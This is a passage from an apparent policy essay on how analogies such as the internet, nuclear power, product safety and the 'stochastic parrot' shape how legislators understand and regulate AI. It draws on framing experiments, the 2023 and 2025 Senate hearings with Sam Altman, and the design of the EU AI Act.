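| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

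The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so one Democrat's answer shifts the party's percentages by more than two points. Still, about half the legislators in each party already thought that recommendations did more harm than good. The researchers gave social media as an example, and a legislator who hears "recommendations" may well think of a teenager's feed before a shop. Someone who brings up recommender systems to reassure legislators, as Senator Cruz did with shopping, can therefore alarm them instead.

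The rows on weapons and policing suggest that lawmakers also use comparisons to judge whose issue AI is, which the public experiments were not designed to detect. A lawmaker who groups AI with policing already knows what her party thinks about policing. Jacobson and colleagues argue that supporters of AI bills exploit this by attaching AI to whichever policy area has the easiest politics, which they call *subsystem shopping*. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI turned into an argument about racial discrimination and passed on party lines. A year later, a bill on facial recognition in schools and policing won Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

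There may now be less room for this kind of maneuver, at least in Washington. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* describes a database of members' statements and bills in which Democrats mostly want more guardrails and Republicans mostly favor a hands-off approach. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told the reporter that much of the earlier bipartisanship had "ground to a halt." Bipartisanship seems to have lasted longer in state legislatures. Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) lists AI regulation among the issues on which the two parties were still working together in February.

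### Are politicians harder to frame?

Political scientists have tested politicians' susceptibility to framing more thoroughly outside AI. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens of those countries. One was Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. According to the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41% of the 154 politicians took the gamble when the options described lives saved, and 80% took it when the same options described lives lost. Among 1,557 citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%. The politicians shifted by 39 points and the citizens by 35, a small difference given how few politicians took part.

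The politicians did no better on other problems. In one, a government had lent $500 million to small businesses and got back less than it expected, and officials were asking for another $100 million to recover the rest. Politicians voted to continue the program more often than citizens did (84% against 71%). Telling some of them that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted an answer made little difference. The experiment had no version in which the program had lost nothing, so part of the gap could be that politicians like loan programs more than citizens do. Politicians also favored the option presented as existing policy more than citizens did. If that carries over to AI, comparisons that place it under an existing body of law, such as product safety, would have an advantage.

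Other researchers have judged politicians more favorably. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us*, tested Dutch members of parliament against prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risks to avoid a loss. The members followed the theory's predictions, but somewhat less than other people did. Their reference point depended more on votes than on policy. A member who hears that AI is like nuclear power may therefore think about how an accident would affect her votes before she considers the harm it would cause. *How politicians make decisions under risk*, an earlier experiment, likewise reports that politicians broke the rules of rational choice but seemed more rational than students.

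Dutch councillors have also judged by resemblance. In 2017, 134 of 186 ranked a woman with a feminist-sounding biography as more likely to be both a bank employee and a feminist than to be one of the two. That is impossible, because anyone who is both is also each one. Councillors who read about 53 troublemakers in their city also set aside no more money than those who read about 23. This second result matters for catastrophic risk because most of the argument there is about scale.

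Vis and Stolwijk's *In “A League of Their Own?”* (2022) found no consensus in the literature on whether politicians make decisions differently from other people. It is safe to assume that framing sways them about as much as it sways the public. Metaphors would then shift the judgments of a few politicians in a hundred, compared with a shift of 39 percentage points in the disease-problem framing experiment.

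### Briefings that spread next door

A small effect on one lawmaker can still reach others, because lawmakers copy each other. The political scientist Adam Zelizer measured this in a southern state legislature, where he worked as an unpaid intern for a veterans' affairs caucus. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) reports a field experiment in which he randomly chose which legislators received research on which bills. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he said that he met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four of 16 bills, with a one-page report and about 15 minutes of talk. For every 20 legislators he briefed, roughly one more signed on as a cosponsor.

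A year later Zelizer went back to find out whether the briefings also influenced legislators who hadn't attended them. Legislators there shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat together and talked all day. For every five legislators who signed on because he had briefed them, about three more signed on because he had briefed their office mate.

In the same program, Christian Fong of the University of Michigan described a similar pattern in Congress. When a member joins a committee mid-session, the colleagues who usually cosponsor her bills start voting with her about four more times a session on that committee's subjects. They had already been voting with her 73% of the time.

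Zelizer warned against applying his figure to contested subjects, because his bills dealt with matters that few people oppose, like scholarships for officer cadets. AI is now contested, but most members have no AI expertise, and they do ask each other. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes nine Democratic lawmakers from seven states who trade information and advice on AI. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who founded the group, said that lobbyists had been going from state to state and sometimes telling different people different things. A comparison that one trusted member of such a group adopts could reach legislatures that no lobbyist has visited, and an experiment on isolated individuals would not capture that effect.

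### Korea, Munich and Vietnam

The experiments described so far lasted minutes, or a session at most. The fullest argument that comparisons shape major decisions concerns the Vietnam War. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked why President Lyndon Johnson's administration began a gradually increasing bombing campaign against North Vietnam in 1965 and then sent large numbers of ground troops to the South, when it could have withdrawn or hit the North much harder.

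Khong argued that officials used analogies to think through what kind of situation they faced, how much was at stake and what to do about it. Analogies also helped them rate each option by its chance of success, its morality and its dangers. This is close to Gentner's idea that people carry over a connected set of relations from one case to another, and it explains how a single word like "Korea" could settle so many of these questions.

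In 1950 North Korea invaded the South, and American troops pushed it back. When they advanced towards the Chinese border, China entered the war. Officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea concluded that North Vietnam was an invader, though they might otherwise have seen a civil war. They expected American troops to succeed and thought it right to send them, but they worried that too much force against the North would bring in China again. The comparison therefore supported intervening gradually and without invading the North, which is roughly what Johnson did.

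The comparison with Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, raised the stakes in Vietnam by suggesting that a concession would lead to a larger war later. It offered much less guidance on how to fight. George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred a comparison with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, and argued that the Americans would fail in Vietnam as the French had. He also listed the ways in which Vietnam differed from Korea. His colleagues were mostly unmoved, which Khong took as a sign that people hold on to an analogy even after someone has shown them its faults.

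An essay on AI metaphors from the Rockefeller Foundation describes Korea as an argument against intervention in the same debate, an example of a quagmire to avoid. In Khong's account, the Korea analogy mainly encouraged intervention. Naming a past case doesn't settle which lesson people will draw from it. Someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons may want a treaty, or may want to be the first to build it.

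### Reasons or excuses?

The rival view is that leaders decide first and look for a precedent afterwards. On this view, Johnson's advisers cited Korea because they already wanted to contain communism, and Ball cited the French war in Vietnam because he already wanted to stay out. If so, analogies mainly justify decisions already made, and changing them would have little effect.

Khong had two main replies to the objection that officials used analogies only to justify the Vietnam War. Officials relied on the same analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade. And an excuse could have justified any kind of war, whereas the Korean analogy pointed to the limited war that Johnson chose. Neither reply is conclusive. Officials in private meetings still have to persuade their colleagues and the president, and Johnson had domestic reasons to keep the war small, since a larger one would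 have endangered his social programs in Congress.

Both patterns appear in a single AI law. Jacobson and colleagues studied a 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps decide which defendants go free before trial. Its supporters first said that the software might be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, supporters began calling it a "black box" instead. They dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. One of its main backers was the head of a trade association for bail insurers, who lose business when judges release defendants without bail. His reasons for wanting a law evidently didn't depend on the metaphor. But Jacobson and colleagues also report that a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Some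 who had opposed the bill then took an interest, so the lawsuit seems to have changed minds.

For frontier models, the most useful evidence would be dated private records, such as staff memos and drafts. If a comparison shapes a member's judgment, it should appear there before she takes a position. If somebody refutes the comparison, she should become less sure of her position, whereas a member who was using it as an excuse will find another excuse, as the Idaho sponsors did.

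If comparisons shape lawmakers' judgments, the details of their bills should also reflect them. Members who compare AI to nuclear weapons should propose licenses and inspections, and members who compare it to consumer products should propose liability and recalls. The comparisons can't have much influence if members with rival comparisons keep sponsoring the same bill, or if members change their comparisons only after their party's position has changed.

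Researchers could also run two experiments. In the first, they would vary the comparison and ask officials to estimate AI's risk, a test not yet run on the public. Hatz and colleagues reached enough officials in a single year to compare two groups this way. In the second, researchers would tell randomly chosen legislators that their party's leaders support or oppose a bill on frontier models, then ask which comparison fits AI best. If the answers follow the leaders, lawmakers are choosing comparisons to suit positions they already hold. Both experiments could find an effect, since the same person can be persuaded by one comparison and use another to justify an existing position. Only the private records would show which happens more often when a real bill is at stake.

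## What comparisons appear in legislative records, and what followed?

There are few records of how lawmakers privately reach their views, but many transcripts of what they say in public. Two hearings are especially easy to compare because Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified about AI at both. He appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023 and the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025. Tech Policy Press published both transcripts (Hendrix, 2023; Lima-Strong, 2025). Senators brought up the internet at both hearings. In 2023 they mostly recalled what Congress had got wrong about it, and in 2025 the chairman offered it as a success to repeat.

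### Regret in 2023

In 2023, Senator Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said the answer was partly up to the people in the room. Used this way, the two inventions stand for a good outcome and a bad one. They aren't reference classes, because nobody could forecast anything from them. A few minutes later, Altman said AI could be a "printing press moment" and didn't mention the bomb. Both men treated the press as a plain success, although it also spread witch-hunting manuals and the propaganda of Europe's religious wars.

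Social media came up far more often. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, said that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and "failed to seize that moment." Dick Durbin said the government had given online platforms breathing space, and he wasn't happy with the outcome. Chris Coons warned against acting as late again, since he expected AI's consequences to be orders of magnitude greater. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, described a mother who complained three times to a company that bullies were using its app against her child. She got no response, the child died by suicide, and the family couldn't sue. Graham blamed Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online services from such suits.

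These senators were grouping AI with technologies that Congress regulated too late. Those technologies need have only Congress's slowness in common, so a listener can accept the comparison without believing that a chatbot works like a social network. Altman's objection that "this is not social media" therefore answered only part of the comparison. He argued that a person uses ChatGPT alone, can check and change what it writes, and can ask for another version, but he conceded that the text may then spread through social media. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, distinguished between reproducing content and generating it. If anything, that distinction makes an AI company more responsible for what its product writes than a platform is for its users' posts.

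### Praise in 2025

Ted Cruz drew the opposite lesson when he opened the 2025 hearing. He said Washington deliberately chose a "light touch" in the 1990s. Congress deregulated with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and in 1998 it enacted a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes so that state laws wouldn't stifle online trade. Cruz credited these decisions with five years of record gains in productivity and investment. He said that Europe regulated more heavily, and that the American economy, about the same size as Europe's in 1993, is now more than 50% larger.

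Cruz praised the Telecommunications Act, which included Section 230, the provision Graham deplored. Cruz's evidence about Europe is also thin. He compared only one pair of economies, and he named two causes of the gap between them, technology and shale oil and gas.

Cruz described the tax moratorium incorrectly. The 1998 law ran for three years, though Congress later extended it several times. It restricted only taxes, and states went on making rules about online fraud and privacy. At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation of AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the idea built on Cruz's internet example. But a three-year limit on certain taxes is weak support for a ten-year limit on nearly every kind of state AI rule.

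Other senators at the two hearings took still other lessons from the internet, as the table shows.

| Senator, party and year | What the senator recalled | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (Democrat), 2023 | Congress's failure to regulate social media | Make rules before the harm happens |
| Graham (Republican), 2023 | Section 230 | Let injured people sue |
| Cruz (Republican), 2025 | Deregulation and the tax moratorium | Regulate lightly and limit state laws |
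| Bernie Moreno (Republican), 2025 | Harm to children online | Agree on protections early |
| Maria Cantwell (Democrat), 2025 | Shared technical standards such as HTTP | Have a federal agency adopt AI standards |
| Tammy Duckworth (Democrat), 2025 | The public research that created the internet | Protect the budgets of national laboratories |

Moreno and Cruz belong to the same party and spoke at the same hearing. The internet is so large and has such a long history that a speaker can find a precedent in it for almost any policy.

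Altman accepted Cruz's version. He put aside his prepared remarks, said the chairman had inspired him, and told a story about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis during the internet boom. He wanted "what happened with the internet" to happen again. Later he repeated his 2023 warning and said it was "a little bit dangerous" to discuss AI in the same way as social media. He accepted the comparison to the internet but rejected the narrower one to social media, which had a worse record. He may have been right, since people use chatbots differently from social networks, but the choice also suited his company.

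At both hearings a senator made the main comparison before any witness had spoken. This is weak evidence of who influenced whom, because senators always give their opening statements first and witnesses submit written testimony beforehand. Altman may have departed from his script because he had picked up a senator's comparison, or because he wanted to flatter the chairman.

### Did the remedies match?

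In 2023 several senators and witnesses proposed remedies that fit their comparisons. Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission, and he wanted the same requirement for powerful AI tools. Peter Welch made the same comparison, and Altman called it "a great analogy." Marcus wanted a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, before any company released a product to a hundred million people. Cory Booker compared AI to the car, which rid New York of its horse manure but also brought tens of thousands of road deaths a year. Several federal agencies regulate cars, and Booker wanted at least one for AI.

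Senator Hawley had raised the atom bomb as a comparison for AI, but the remedy he proposed was one American law uses for defective products, not atom bombs. He wanted to let injured people sue AI companies rather than rely on agencies, which he said usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate.

Within a few minutes, Graham compared AI to a nuclear plant, which needs a license, and to a ladder, whose maker has to meet standards and can be sued. He also brought up the billboard company that isn't liable for a slander somebody else puts on its billboard. That was the reasoning behind Section 230, and he didn't want the same outcome again. The comparisons fit his remedies of licensing, standards and liability almost too well. A person who reasons from a single comparison would probably end up with a single remedy, so Graham may well have wanted all three before he looked for examples.

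Alex Padilla told viewers that AI "is not new" and mentioned autocorrect and suggested text replies. He didn't use the comparison to argue that the risk is low, and a few minutes later he said that generative AI has a different risk profile from other AI tools. He mainly worried that companies would neglect languages other than English, as he thought social media companies had.

The comparisons that dominated each hearing did not lead directly to a law. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a joint framework that called for legal liability and an independent body to license advanced AI models. Hawley had thus accepted an agency within four months, although nobody had refuted his argument against agencies. Congress did not enact the framework. Two weeks after the 2025 hearing, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The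 Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1, and Cruz voted with the majority. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed removing it, argued that states had to be able to protect children and artists as long as Congress had not done so. Her argument resembled the lesson Moreno drew from the internet, and it prevailed over the lesson Cruz drew.

Altman's position changed more than his comparisons did. In 2023 he told senators that his first reform would be an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most capable models. In 2025, when Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be, Altman said it would be "disastrous." He still said that self-regulation wasn't enough, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned how the world works. Much else had changed too. The Senate had a new majority, and the Commerce Committee held the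 second hearing, which was called "Winning the AI Race." Amy Klobuchar was the only senator who spoke at both hearings.

### Six hearings and three beliefs

A larger sample helps with some of these problems. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach listed the witnesses and the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines in the transcripts and grouped them into themes, looking for shared understandings of AI.

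The idea came partly from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote about a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers had developed with public money. The harvester eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, and when farm workers' representatives sued, many people dismissed them as opponents of progress. Leach wanted to know whether beliefs about AI could lead people to dismiss objections in the same way.

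Leach found three such beliefs, which industry witnesses often stated and senators took up. The first is that AI has tremendous potential benefits. Altman said that his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't yet do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses," without the qualification. The second belief is that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle," and Booker also said nobody could put it back. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism," is that American companies build AI that carries American values, and that light regulation is the American way.

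Cruz's 2025 argument closely fits the third belief, although Leach's sample ended in 2024. This is some evidence that the categories apply beyond the hearings they came from.

The evidence that industry led and senators followed is weaker. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so in that example the senator spoke first. Leach also shortened some quotations in ways that change their meaning. He quotes Booker saying that this is the best time to be alive because of technology and innovation, but in Hendrix's transcript Booker's next sentence is that the destructiveness he has seen from recent technologies "is what really concerns me." Leach also quotes Durbin listing the benefits of AI but leaves out his next words, that the danger "is profound as well." Leach did the coding alone, and a second, independent coder might have put both senators in a different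 group.

The paper's abstract describes the participants as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry, but this too depends on who counts as industry. Leach lists eight of the 21 witnesses as industry alone. The count rises to ten with Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach lists as both academics and industry, and to 13 with everyone else who works or has worked at a technology company. Counting Marcus and Bengio as representatives of industry is misleading, because both had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

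Leach also relies on a contested comparison. The paper describes language models as "stochastic parrots," one of the terms on Maas's list. If the models only copy and never learn, the senators were gullible about AI's benefits, but fears of extremely capable AI are exaggerated too. The claim that models only copy is hard to reconcile with the gold-medal results of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. Leach analyzes the senators' comparisons as products of power and interest, but uses the parrot comparison as if it were simply a description. Blumenthal did drop Altman's qualification, though, and that point doesn't depend on the parrot comparison.

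### Counting frames

Researchers can also count frames across many more documents than one person could read closely. Daniel Schiff, who helped run the email experiment on state legislators, did this twice. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), he coded 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. The documents often mentioned ethics, but most of the events and statistics they cited concerned economic benefits or competition between countries. So did most of the solutions, such as research funding and a larger technical workforce. When officials proposed something on trust or transparency, they often justified it as a way to get more people to use AI.

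Anyone who predicted policy by counting mentions of ethics would have expected more rules to protect people than officials proposed. Schiff suggests that officials find it easier to act on problems that seem to have a technical fix, such as privacy, than on problems such as inequality, where any solution might conflict with the goal of innovation.

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examines whether the public's way of framing AI spreads to Congress. Schiff compared about five million Twitter messages on AI from the public with messages from members of the two Congresses that sat between 2017 and 2020. He sorted the messages into economic, geopolitical and ethical frames, then used statistical models of how each series changed over time. Roughly, these models test whether the public's earlier posts help predict members' later posts, beyond what the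 members' own earlier posts predict.

Public attention to AI came before congressional attention only when the public was discussing the economy. More public discussion of ethics was not followed by more discussion of ethics among members of Congress. As with any study of timing, an outside event could explain part of the result. If a big company announced layoffs, the public might post about it within the hour and members the next day, without the members having read any of the public's posts.

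Both studies used categories that Schiff chose for AI policy, so their counts are hard to compare with those of researchers who chose other categories. Daniel Stone's *Narrative Frames* (2026) tries to solve this with a common list of 49 frames. To build it, Stone sorted 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a database of everyday metaphors such as "argument is war," into themes, then checked the themes against 82 earlier studies of metaphor in politics. A researcher who codes a hearing with a fixed list can also notice which frames nobody used, and Stone suggests that language models could eventually do the coding at scale.

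At the 2025 hearing, nobody asked whether AI might turn out like the atom bomb. Speakers mentioned nuclear technology as a race that America had won, a source of electricity for data centers, and a weapon that someone might build with a model's help. Looking for missing comparisons reveals this change since 2023, which a count of the word "nuclear" would miss.

Stone's list is a coding method, so it doesn't show how often anyone uses a frame or whether it persuades people. It may also miss the comparisons that matter most in hearings. Senators who bring up Section 230 mean that AI is literally another technology of the same kind, and a list that grew out of metaphors like "argument is war" may have no good place for a precedent.

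### From toys to training runs

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of a comparison that became law. The European Commission modeled its April 2021 proposal on EU product-safety law, which covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer must check a product against the requirements before selling it, keep technical records and attach a CE mark. Inspectors can then order unsafe products off the market. The Commission applied the same steps to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning safety components of regulated products and systems for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It proposed to ban a few uses, require some disclosure for others, and leave most alone.

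Several researchers have traced this design to how the Commission described AI. *What problems is the AI act solving?* finds that Commission officials presented AI as both an opportunity and a threat, which makes it natural to sort uses by risk. Af Malmborg (2023), in *Narrative dynamics in European Commission AI policy*, followed the Commission's narratives from its first communication on AI to its legislative proposal. Cruz described Europe as America's opposite, but Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, argue that the EU's approach repeats Silicon Valley's faith in technical solutions.

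Under a product-safety law, a product's risk depends on what it is for. This works reasonably well for software that ranks job applicants, because it has one purpose and a company can test it for that purpose, but badly for a model that can write a cover letter, a computer virus or a legal brief. At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended the European approach of regulating uses. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool that writes a joke can produce something for election fraud, so she didn't see how a law could tell the uses apart in advance.

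European lawmakers had the same problem, because ChatGPT came out while they were still negotiating the Act. The final version entered into force in August 2024 and includes separate duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

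The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the number. The amount of work that goes into making a toy or lift does not put it in a stricter class. A model's class depends on its size, regardless of its use, on the assumption that bigger models can do more.

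Altman had suggested something similar in 2023, when he told Senator Jon Ossoff that a threshold of computing power would be the easiest way to decide which models need a license, though it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He thought a threshold of capabilities would be more accurate but harder to write. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have been above the European threshold and below the American one. Either threshold can go out of date, as the American export controls on "high-performance computers" did in the 1990s, because a developer with better algorithms can build an equally capable model with less computation.

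The general-purpose rules also resemble the EU's law on social media. The Digital Services Act of 2022 places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which have to assess and reduce "systemic risks." Both laws set a size threshold, use the term "systemic risk" and make the Commission the main enforcer. Lawmakers may have based one law on the other or reused a structure their lawyers knew. The EU already had the kind of social media regulation that the American senators wished they had passed.

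A study of the European Parliament suggests that a new comparison did not change the law. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the narratives in parliamentary documents on AI from 2020 to 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works, reports that these narratives stayed largely the same even after ChatGPT's release. Throughout, the documents expressed confidence that governments can govern AI effectively, called for coordinated regulation, and cast some actors as heroes and others as beneficiaries.

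The text of the law changed a great deal, but the Parliament's account of AI hardly did. That account may have been broad enough to cover both versions of the law, since "we can govern this" fits a rule about toys as well as a rule about training runs. American local officials became much more worried about AI between 2022 and 2023. Members of the European Parliament may have too, but parliamentary documents might not show it, because they are compromises between parties and their drafters tend to reuse agreed language.

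The limits of the EU's legal powers could also explain the product-safety design. The EU has broad powers to harmonize rules for what companies sell across its internal market, but much weaker powers over national security, which member states keep. Commission officials who wanted to regulate AI therefore had a strong legal reason to treat it as a product, and they had decades of experience with product rules. They might have written much the same law even if nobody had found the comparison convincing.

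It is easier to establish what followed from the comparison than what caused it. Product-safety law relies on detailed technical standards, which for toys and lifts build on long experience of accidents. For AI, such standards hardly existed. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* discusses their complexity and timeline, and the option of postponing the high-risk requirements. The EU then postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028 through an amendment in force since July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for general-purpose models, which fit the product comparison least, are already in force, while those for high-risk systems, which the comparison was meant for, are not.

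### What speakers say and what they believe

Claire Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* makes the strongest claim about records like these, that stories are central drivers of AI law across countries. Its case studies include the American memory of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as the prelude to the country's own success in space. As with Maas's historical episodes, nobody can rerun these cases with a different story, and AI law has many other causes, such as the EU's legal powers.

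The opening of the 2023 hearing is an extreme example of the gap between what legislators say and what they believe. The audience heard Blumenthal's voice warn about "what happens when technology outpaces regulation." Blumenthal then explained that ChatGPT had written the remarks and that software trained on his speeches had spoken them. A researcher who coded that passage as the senator's own statement would probably have recorded his opinion correctly but misidentified the source. Staff write many opening statements without disclosing it, and senators also speak with voters, donors and television news in mind.

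The transcripts contain smaller errors. Hendrix's, which he calls a rush transcript, merges one of Altman's answers with Hawley's question, so Hawley seems to say that OpenAI isn't training GPT-5. Lima-Strong's attributes a passage by Senator Todd Young to Cruz. A program that counted comparisons by speaker would make mistakes that a person who knew the senators would avoid.

A stronger test would include every AI hearing in a given period, because a researcher who picks only two can choose those that support the argument. At least two people would code the transcripts without seeing the speakers' names or parties. They would record each comparison separately from the lesson drawn from it, since a comparison to the internet alone reveals almost nothing about what a senator wants. As with private records, the researchers would then check whether a member made the comparison before or after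 taking a position on a bill.

Even the right order wouldn't prove influence, because something else, such as a briefing or a news story, could have produced both. To test for influence, researchers would need some members who heard a comparison and others who missed it for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Scheduling conflicts at hearings create a few such cases. In 2023, for example, Padilla was going back and forth to another committee's hearing on AI, and Ossoff had a noon meeting. Researchers could check whether senators who heard a comparison later repeated it, or sponsored bills that fit it, more often than those who missed it because of a scheduling conflict.

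Only thirteen senators spoke at the 2023 hearing, probably too few to detect a comparison's effect. If a comparison moves about four people in a hundred, as Brugman and colleagues' average for political metaphors implies, the expected number of those senators who changed their minds is about 0.5. The 50 state legislatures, which have more than 7,000 members in total, are a more promising place to look.

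## What do autocorrect and recommender systems reveal and hide about frontier models?

Senators Cruz and Padilla both correctly reminded their audiences that people already use AI when a phone corrects their spelling. Autocorrect and frontier models have since become more alike. In 2023 Apple began running its autocorrect on a transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots use. But lawmakers don't hold hearings about autocorrect, so the worry about frontier models must come mostly from how they differ from it.

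### Predicting the next word

The simplest way to predict the next word is to count. If "thank" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of old messages and "you" follows it 950 times, a phone should suggest "you". Counting also runs into the reference class problem, because one word gives little context, while a specific sequence of twenty words has rarely been written before, which usually leaves nothing to count.

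A language model avoids this problem by calculating probabilities instead of counting. Engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and it gives every possible next token a probability. During training, it gets a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. If "email" follows "Thank you for your", a model that gave "email" a 10% probability gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gave it 40% gets 0.9. A program then nudges each number in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. Because the model uses the same numbers for every sentence, it can treat a new sentence like similar ones in its training data.

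A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a program uses those probabilities to pick one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. People who call a chatbot "autocomplete on steroids" are referring to this process, and the phrase accurately describes how the chatbot produces text.

But a model fresh from this stage only continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. So companies train it further. People write sample answers for it to imitate. Raters compare pairs of answers, and engineers train the model towards the ones they prefer. The model also attempts problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions or code that must pass a test, and engineers reinforce whatever led to a right answer. That last kind of training doesn't reward resemblance to human writing. The model still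 produces one token at a time, but "predicting the next word" now describes the format of its output better than what it has learned to do.

If the model writes a command to search the web or run a program, the software around it can also carry out the command and add the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Developers call a model in this kind of loop an agent. An agent can run for days, keep notes and hand work to other copies of itself.

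### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made the best-known argument that language models are less than they seem. Published before ChatGPT, it claimed that these models don't understand language and succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". GPT-3, the best-known large model at the time, could write a passable essay but usually failed to add two five-digit numbers.

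The argument depends on a distinction between form and meaning that Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has made for years. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) defines form as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. On this view, a model that trains on text gets only the form and cannot reach the meaning, however much text it processes. In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), Bender said the parrot metaphor was about not being fooled. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust fluent sentences that nobody meant.

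The usual reply is that a training objective doesn't limit what a model may learn in order to meet it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of predicting the next word on the last page of a detective novel, when the detective is about to name the murderer. A reader who has followed the clues will predict the name better than one who knows only which words tend to follow which. Training a model to predict well enough would therefore reward something like following the clues.

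That is only an argument about what could happen, and experiments on what does happen point both ways. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on nothing but lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity with an error of under 2%, and when they altered that activity to flip a piece, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. So the model had learned to represent a board it had never been shown. In 2024, however, Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a model that predicted the turns of New York taxi routes almost perfectly. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%, and the street map they recovered from its predictions made little sense. Critics can fairly cite the second result, but it isn't reassuring about risk, since a system that works until conditions change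 can do damage because people have come to rely on it.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Few had expected a proof so soon. Williams notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and later added an update because some readers had missed the joke.

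The joke undercuts the popular version of the metaphor, in which a parrot can only repeat what it has heard, but it doesn't quite refute the 2021 argument. A Lean proof is pure form, and a program can check it without understanding what a prime number is. Someone who shares Bender's view can therefore accept the proof and still deny that Claude understands it. But that view is much less reassuring than officials might think, because attacks on encryption and malicious programs are also made of symbols. If manipulating form is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a lack of understanding, supposing it is real, puts no obvious limit on the harm a model could do.

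Some critics now argue on other grounds. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, argue that the issue is in what sense language models work and who bears the burden, rather than whether they work. The artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *On flocks*, describes moving away from the parrot metaphor for agents in particular. He saw a diagram of how Claude's coding agents work together as a vindication of his existing term, "stochastic flocks", which at least conveys that there are several agents and that they do things.

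### What people learn from a keyboard

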